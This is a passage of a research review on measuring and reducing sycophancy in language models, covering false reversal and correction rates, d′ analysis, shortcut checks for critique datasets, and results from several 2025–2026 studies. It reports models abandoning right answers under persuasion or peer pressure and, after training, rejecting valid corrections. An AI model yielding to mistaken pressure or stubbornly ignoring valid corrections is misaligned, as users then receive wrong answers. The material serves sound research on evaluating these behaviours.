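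They then fine-tuned each model on 400 of these cases, teaching it to identify the rhetorical tactics and keep its answer. For comparison, they tested the original models with an instruction to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows how often the models avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Before | With the instruction | After fine-tuning |
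|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning helped three of the models a lot and barely changed the others. The larger Llama model resisted much better when given a one-line instruction than after training on its own failures. Mistral's improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Its overall score before training is given as 35.7%, but the detailed results for its three sets of questions average 38%, 55% and 56%, and an overall average can't be lower than all three.

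Huang and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and it is a weak test of whether selecting hard cases helps. They didn't train any model on unselected cases, so we can't tell whether the selection made a difference. All the messages argued for a wrong answer, so a model that learned to ignore every argument would get a perfect score.

The messages also contain an obvious cue. Three of the four basic templates introduce the false claim with the words "Therefore, we have to accept that". A model could learn to keep its answer whenever it sees this phrase, and the tests used the same kinds of message as the training.

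Laban and colleagues compared selected and unselected training data in the last two rows of their table. For the selected data, they chose conversations based on Mistral's own answers, to include cases where it makes errors. Accuracy dropped by 6.1 points with this selection and 3.8 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to think that the selection helped.

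A single trial also doesn't reliably show what misleads a model. Hao and colleagues picked 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept the right answer after seeing a bare wrong one. When they retested these cases with new calls and somewhat different prompts, the bare wrong answer misled GPT-4o in 45.5% of them. A builder who selects critiques by their effect should test each one several times.

The builder should also select valid critiques this way, keeping those the author wrongly rejects, so that a model trained on the set doesn't learn to use persuasiveness as a shortcut for judging validity.

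### Can a classifier predict validity from the critique alone?

A dataset builder can check for shortcut cues by training a classifier to predict whether a critique is valid from its text, without the question or the first answer. If half of the critiques are valid, a classifier with no such cues should get about half of the labels right. Getting 70% right would mean that the text contains cues to the label.

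Researchers have used this kind of test in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than chance, but these "hypothesis-only" baselines did far better than that on widely used datasets. One reason was that people asked to write a sentence contradicting the premise often used negative words such as "nobody".

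All critiques of the same question should go either into the classifier's training data or into its test data, since otherwise it can memorise which answers are right. The test data also has to be large enough. For a balanced set with *n* test critiques, the 95% margin of error around chance is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 critiques and 7 with 200, so a classifier's 55% accuracy on 200 critiques could be due to chance.

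A classifier can score above chance without using a shortcut. A capable one can tell that "the average of two speeds always lies halfway between them" is false without seeing the train problem, and an author that rejects the critique for this reason is right to do so. It makes sense to train one classifier only on crude features, such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words, and to require it to score at chance. A language model that reads the whole text may do better for legitimate reasons. The builder can read the critiques that this model classifies most confidently to see what it relies on.

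A set made entirely by re-pairing critiques passes this check automatically, but its first answers can still reveal the labels. Running the crude classifier on those answers alone would help catch this.

The check can't detect the problem that Wu and colleagues ran into. Their planted errors often matched natural ones digit for digit, so a classifier that saw only the wrong step could hardly have told them apart. The important difference was whether the model would have made the same error at that point, which the text of the error doesn't show.

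### Testing on a critic the author hasn't met

The builder can keep one critic out of the training set and test the author on its critiques, to check whether the author has learned to handle only one source of mistakes. The best choice is a critic that was meant to be accurate, since its mistakes are closest to those the author will meet in use. Giving a new prompt to a critic that already wrote training examples is a weaker test, because the same model may make the same mistakes under both prompts.

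The untrained author should take the same test, because some critics are easier to resist than others. Here are some invented false reversal rates on the same questions:

| | Untrained author | Trained author |
|---|---|---|
| Critics used in training | 40% | 10% |
| New critic | 30% | 27% |

The trained author's 27% is only three points better than before training. Nearly all of the improvement is limited to the critics it trained with. The builder should make the same comparison for successful corrections, using valid critiques from both sources.

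Comparisons between critics should use the same questions for each one. When Hao and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with Qwen3-Max as the writer of specific false reasons, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 45% of the time, down from 54%. But they selected the cases separately for each writer, so the difference may come from the cases instead of the writing.

The hardest FlipFlop tests use new tasks and new challenges together, so they can't show which caused the remaining drop. A builder can separate the two effects by testing a new critic on familiar subjects and a familiar critic on new subjects.

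If the author does badly only with the new critic, the obvious fix is to add some of that critic's mistakes to the training set. The builder then needs another unfamiliar critic for the next test.

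## Does the trained author judge critiques, or only yield less often?

A test with only invalid critiques can't separate good judgement from stubbornness, because an author that ignores all criticism never abandons a right answer. The Llama-2-13B model that Chen and colleagues trained kept far more of its right answers when challenged, but it also nearly stopped correcting its wrong ones.

Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a model that looks harder to mislead may just adopt fewer suggestions from any source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source that the prompt called reliable, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet.

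### Two rates and what the errors cost

Bui measures revision on tasks that divide into checkable requirements, such as the behaviours a program must have. A test suite or grader marks each requirement as met or unmet, before and after the feedback. The *false reversal rate*, $p_{FR}$, is the share of met requirements that the author breaks after mistaken criticism. The *successful correction rate*, $p_{SC}$, is the share of unmet requirements that the author repairs after valid feedback, so an author that accepts a valid objection but repairs the answer badly gets no credit.

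Balanced accuracy combines the two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{(1-p_{FR})+p_{SC}}{2}$$

An author that never revises scores 50%, and so does one that always does what the critic wants. The expected error cost also takes into account how bad each mistake is:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{c_{\text{break}}\,p_{FR}+c_{\text{miss}}\,(1-p_{SC})}{2}$$

Here $c_{\text{break}}$ is the cost of breaking correct work and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of leaving a real error in place. This version assumes equal numbers of valid and invalid critiques. If the valid share is *v*, the cost becomes

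$$\text{cost}=(1-v)\,c_{\text{break}}\,p_{FR}+v\,c_{\text{miss}}\,(1-p_{SC})$$

The table applies these formulas to three invented authors. Both costs are 1, so the expected cost is the share of critiques that end in an error.

| Author | Successful corrections | False reversals | Balanced accuracy | Errors when 50% of critiques are valid | Errors when 90% are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
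| Trained on set A | 50% | 27% | 61.5% | 38.5% | 47.7% |
| Trained on set B | 80% | 27% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 20.7% |

Both training sets cut false reversals by more than half. But when 90% of critiques are valid, the author trained on set A makes twice as many errors as the untrained author. The author trained on set B does better than the untrained author whatever the share of valid critiques and however the two kinds of error are weighted, because training on set B reduces false reversals without increasing the other kind of error. A method that improves only balanced accuracy could still do worse than no training for some shares or weightings.

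### Separating judgement from willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to tell what changed. Suppose the author forms an impression of how strong the case for revising is, and revises when that impression passes a threshold. Valid critiques tend to produce stronger impressions than invalid ones, but the two ranges overlap. The measure *d′* ("d prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

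$$d'=z(p_{SC})-z(p_{FR})$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 60% becomes 0.25 and 27% becomes −0.61. For the three invented authors, this gives:

- untrained: 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59
- trained on set A: 0 − (−0.61) = 0.61
- trained on set B: 0.84 − (−0.61) = 1.45

Set A made the author less willing to revise but hardly changed its judgement. Set B improved its judgement.

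A separate measure, the *criterion*, gives the threshold as −½[*z*($p_{SC}$) + *z*($p_{FR}$)]. Higher values mean the author is more reluctant to revise. The untrained author's criterion is −0.55, and training on set A raises it to 0.31.

Unlike *d′*, balanced accuracy doesn't separate judgement from willingness to yield. An author that made 98% of the possible corrections and 73% of the possible false reversals would have a *d′* of about 1.45 and a balanced accuracy of 63%. Raising its threshold for yielding until the rates were 80% and 27% would increase its balanced accuracy to 76.5% with no gain in judgement, and its *d′* would still be about 1.45.

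*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses these measures, to study when language models act, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses them to study when models refuse requests. The theory assumes that pressure to give one response moves the threshold but does not change *d′*. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models' judgements of texts and found that it held approximately.

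Estimating *d′* well takes a reasonable number of critiques. With 100 valid and 100 invalid ones, the 95% margin of error around a *d′* of 1.45 is about 0.4. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *d′* infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing it. When rates are that extreme, the correction largely determines the result, so it's better to look at the two rates directly.

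### Recording claims before reading the complaint

Bui's paper tests a method called Thinking-in-Bets, which involves no training. Before the agent reads the user's reply, it privately lists the main claims its work rests on, the evidence for each claim and how confident it is in each. It then reconsiders only the claims that the reply concerns. If its confidence in a claim is still at least 0.5, it keeps that part of the work. If the user objects vaguely to a claim the agent is confident in, the agent asks which case failed.

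The clearest result comes from the test with finished reports and calculations. The method reduced false reversals from 55% to 12%, while successful corrections fell from 24 of 25 to 23. By the formula above, *d′* rose from about 1.6 to 2.6, although 25 flawed drafts are too few for a precise figure. The timing matters, because false reversals fell only to 45% when the agents wrote the same list after reading the criticism.

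In patch review, the method reduced false reversals from 12.2% to 0.02%, but this result is harder to interpret. In a side comparison on this kind of review, Bui reports a balanced accuracy of 0.556 for Gemini 4.0 Argon with the method. If Argon made almost no false reversals there either, it acted on only about 11% of the valid complaints.

On Bui's hard exam questions, where half of the hints were valid, Thinking-in-Bets raised balanced accuracy by 5.7 to 7.4 percentage points on the four models tested. But a prompt telling the model to be extremely stubborn raised it by 4.4 to 7.4 points and matched Thinking-in-Bets on one model. These models gave in so readily that making them firmer helped even without better judgement.

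On SycEval, a set of open-ended questions, false reversals fell for all five models, but balanced accuracy also fell for four of them. The table shows each model without and with the method. Bui reports the false reversals and balanced accuracy, and the other two columns are calculated from these.

| Gemini model | False reversals | Successful corrections | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.3% → 8.3% | 73.7% → 63.1% | 1.58 → 1.72 |
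| 3.5 Flash | 9.4% → 5.4% | 64.2% → 45.8% | 1.68 → 1.50 |
| 3.6 Flash | 10.8% → 5.8% | 69.0% → 52.0% | 1.73 → 1.62 |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.9% → 6.4% | 61.1% → 55.0% | 1.41 → 1.65 |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.5% → 3.6% | 43.5% → 35.2% | 1.21 → 1.42 |

Every model became less willing to revise. *d′* rose for three models and fell for two, and with 1,000 questions per model, changes in *d′* of this size could be due to chance.

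The method hurt results badly on a set of financial questions where more than 70% of the replies contained a helpful hint. The share of tasks that passed after the reply fell from 66% to 20% for the weakest model and from 74% to 42% for 3.8 Flash. Only Argon, whose first calculations were much better, stayed close to its original result, falling from 86% to 84%. Bui attributes the losses to models keeping their wrong first guesses.

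### Six instructions and one trade-off

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked whether instructions to resist pressure make models more selective. They tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

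Each model first answered alone, then saw the question again with a note that four other AI assistants had all agreed on a different answer. If the model had been right, the assistants' answer was wrong, and *resistance* is the share of these questions on which the model kept its answer. If the model had been wrong, the assistants' answer was right, and *receptivity* is the share of these questions on which the model switched to it. Resistance is therefore one minus the false reversal rate, and receptivity is the successful correction rate.

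The assistants' answers were scripted and gave no reasons, and the prompt didn't remind the model of its own first answer, so the test was simpler than responding to a critique. But the pressure was strong. The models replaced 22.8% of their right answers with the wrong group's answer on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA.

Hussain and Nielbo compared four methods from earlier work with two of their own, the last two in the table. The *d′* values follow from the average rates they report.

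| Method | What it changes | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | *d′*, MMLU | *d′*, GPQA | *d′*, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 74.9% | 59.6% | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Devil's Advocate | One assistant gives a third answer, also wrong | 76.4% | 55.9% | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Question Distillation | Tells the model to focus only on the question | 80.0% | 53.8% | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
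| Empowered Persona | Tells the model it is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Reflection | Asks the model to reconsider the question | 82.8% | 44.3% | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Allows a change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Reasoning-first | Has the model work through the question before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

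The first five methods require an immediate answer. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity, these five and the case with no method fell close to a straight downward line, which they call the frontier, on each set of questions (R² between 0.80 and 0.90). The line also slopes downward within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within every model on the other two sets, so it isn't an artefact of averaging different models.

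A method on this line gains resistance only by losing receptivity. Reflection, for example, gained 7.9 points of resistance on MMLU and lost 15.3 points of receptivity. Most of these methods also reduced judgement a little, so their *d′* values are slightly worse than the line suggests.

Anchored Reconsideration is the most instructive failure. Hussain and Nielbo wrote it to make models selective rather than firm, by telling them to change an answer only if they could identify a specific reason. But it ended up on the same line as the others. The assistants' answers gave no reasons and the model had no time to work out the question, so it had little basis for being selective.

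Only reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity, and only on questions the models could work out. On 20 MMLU subjects such as mathematics, physics and accounting, it raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%, increasing *d′* from 0.87 to 1.37. On the 37 subjects that mostly require recall, neither rate changed significantly. Reasoning didn't help on SimpleQA, where there is nothing to derive, or on GPQA, where these models rarely reach the right answer.

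Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the general pattern, so the result still needs a test on new questions. They did apply their rule consistently, since a rater who knew only the written rule made the same choice for 56 of the 57 subjects.

The gain may also have come from the models getting better at solving the questions rather than at deciding whom to believe. Their first answers were immediate, and reasoning by itself might have corrected many of the wrong ones. The study has no condition in which the models reason without seeing the other assistants' answers.

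None of the six methods involved training, so the study can't show whether training on a mixed critique set would move a model off the line. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) did examine training methods, and found that they often improve either resistance to pressure or acceptance of evidence at the expense of the other, even when the training targets both. It suggests that this is because the two rely partly on the same components of the model.

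Persuasion-Balanced Training improved both rates in its 70B model, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Its 8B model's choices depended mostly on how plausible it found the two answers. Training can change how plausible a model finds an answer, while an instruction to be firm gives it no new information about the question.

### Do trained models accept valid corrections?

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for over-resistance. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, added the sentence "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure", and measured how often the model accepted the correction.

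One model had been fine-tuned on synthetic data like that of Wei and colleagues, which teaches a model not to follow a user's mistaken opinion. Another had been trained with GRPO, using a reward for the final answer. The third had been trained with Beigi and colleagues' own method, SMART, which searches many possible chains of reasoning and rewards each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. For comparison, they also asked the models to think step by step without any training.

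Each cell below gives the model's accuracy when the question contains a user's mistaken claim, followed by how often the model accepts a valid correction.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 4.2% / 75.2% | 9.3% / 60.9% | 7.5% / 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 20.1% / 35.2% | 23.8% / 27.4% | 21.6% / 46.7% |
| GRPO | 28.0% / 47.8% | 31.4% / 35.9% | 37.0% / 50.2% |
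| SMART | 48.4% / 72.1% | 42.6% / 64.8% | 50.3% / 79.6% |

The fine-tuned models rejected more than half of the valid corrections, and the fine-tuned Mistral rejected nearly three quarters. They weren't good at resisting mistaken claims either. SMART did better than fine-tuning and GRPO on both measures with every model, so its advantage isn't just a difference in how readily the models yield.

Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the original models accepted valid corrections without a special prompt, so we don't know how much of the fine-tuned models' over-resistance came from the fine-tuning. The step-by-step figures are the closest substitute for a baseline.

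We also can't calculate *d′* from these figures. It requires a false reversal rate, which would count only the questions that the model first answered correctly. The first figure in each cell is accuracy over all the questions, including those the model couldn't answer even without a misleading claim. Without one, the original models got between 48% and 57% right.

SMART trained only on misleading examples, which either challenged a right answer or included a false claim in the question, so its training set was not mixed. Its models still accepted most valid corrections, which is surprising given the results of resist-only training in Persuasion-Balanced Training. One possible reason is that SMART rewards reasoning that leads to the correct answer, so the model gains little from rejecting challenges out of habit. The valid corrections also named the correct answer, so the model only had to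 recognise it.

### The length of the reply

The reply length a test allows can change the results as much as training does. Lee challenged small models without giving a reason and limited their replies to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The table compares short and long limits on the same questions, with *d′* computed from Lee's rates.

| Model and questions | Limit | False reversals | Successful corrections | *d′* |
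|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | 0.22 |
| | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 0.35 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | 1.00 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | 1.79 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | 0.35 |
| | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | 0.43 |

With the short reply limit, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points after the challenge. With the long limit, the same model's accuracy rose by 3.8 points, because it had room to work through the question again and corrected more of its mistakes. False reversals stayed about the same.

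Lee also tried to reduce false reversals by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. In Qwen3-4B, which had to answer without reasoning, steering cut false reversals from 6.1% to zero. But accuracy didn't change, and successful corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, a loss that a test counting only false reversals would have missed.

Trained authors have to be compared under the same token limit, one long enough for nearly all of them to finish. Training on written targets often changes how much an author writes. Short targets may lead it to reason less and correct fewer errors, which would look like over-resistance. Targets with worked explanations may lead it to correct more errors simply because it writes more. Even a shared limit can be unfair, since it cuts off the wordier author more often. At 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7% of its right answers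 when the limit cut off its reply, compared with 12.4% when it finished, although harder questions may also lead to longer replies.

### First answers and bare challenges

Training can also change the author's first answers, and therefore which questions count toward each rate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which a model changes its answers reflects both how far a claim moves the model and how firmly it held the answer to begin with. It finds that the later stages of training mostly affect firmness.

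Lucky guesses are an extreme case of a weakly held answer. Hussain and Nielbo divided a model's right answers into those it kept when one assistant disagreed and those it gave up. On MMLU, four assistants overturned 14.7% of the first group and 73.4% of the second. An author whose training only replaced guesses with knowledge would therefore make fewer false reversals without having learned anything about critiques. Testing both authors on questions that both answer reliably when asked several times reduces this problem.

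Accuracy after a challenge has a related weakness. If *q* is the share of first answers that are right, Lee's break-even rule says that a challenge raises accuracy only when

$$q<\frac{p_{SC}}{p_{SC}+p_{FR}}$$

For OLMo-2 7B on ARC, the right-hand side is 74.2%, but the model got 76.6% of its first answers right, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. An author whose first answers improve can therefore start losing accuracy under challenge, even if it responds to challenges exactly as before.

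Even a fair gain in *d′* doesn't prove that the author learned to judge critiques. Lee's challenge is the same sentence whether the answer is right or wrong, so the models could get a positive *d′* only by rechecking their own work. To find out whether a trained author also uses the critic's reasons, the builder can test it on the same answers with a bare challenge and with a full critique, preferably from a critic kept out of the training set. If *d′* rises equally in both tests, the author has probably become better at rechecking. A larger rise with full critiques would suggest that it has learned to evaluate the reasons.

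Bui's exam questions allow a rough version of this comparison, because the models faced both bare criticism and criticism with a specific hint. For 3.5 Flash-Lite, Thinking-in-Bets raised balanced accuracy by 19.8 points under bare criticism, from 25.6% to 45.4%, but by only 6.1 points with hints. For 3.8 Flash, the gains were 7.6 points under bare criticism and 7.4 with hints. The gain was not larger with hints for any of the four models, so there is no sign that the method made them better at evaluating what a critic says.
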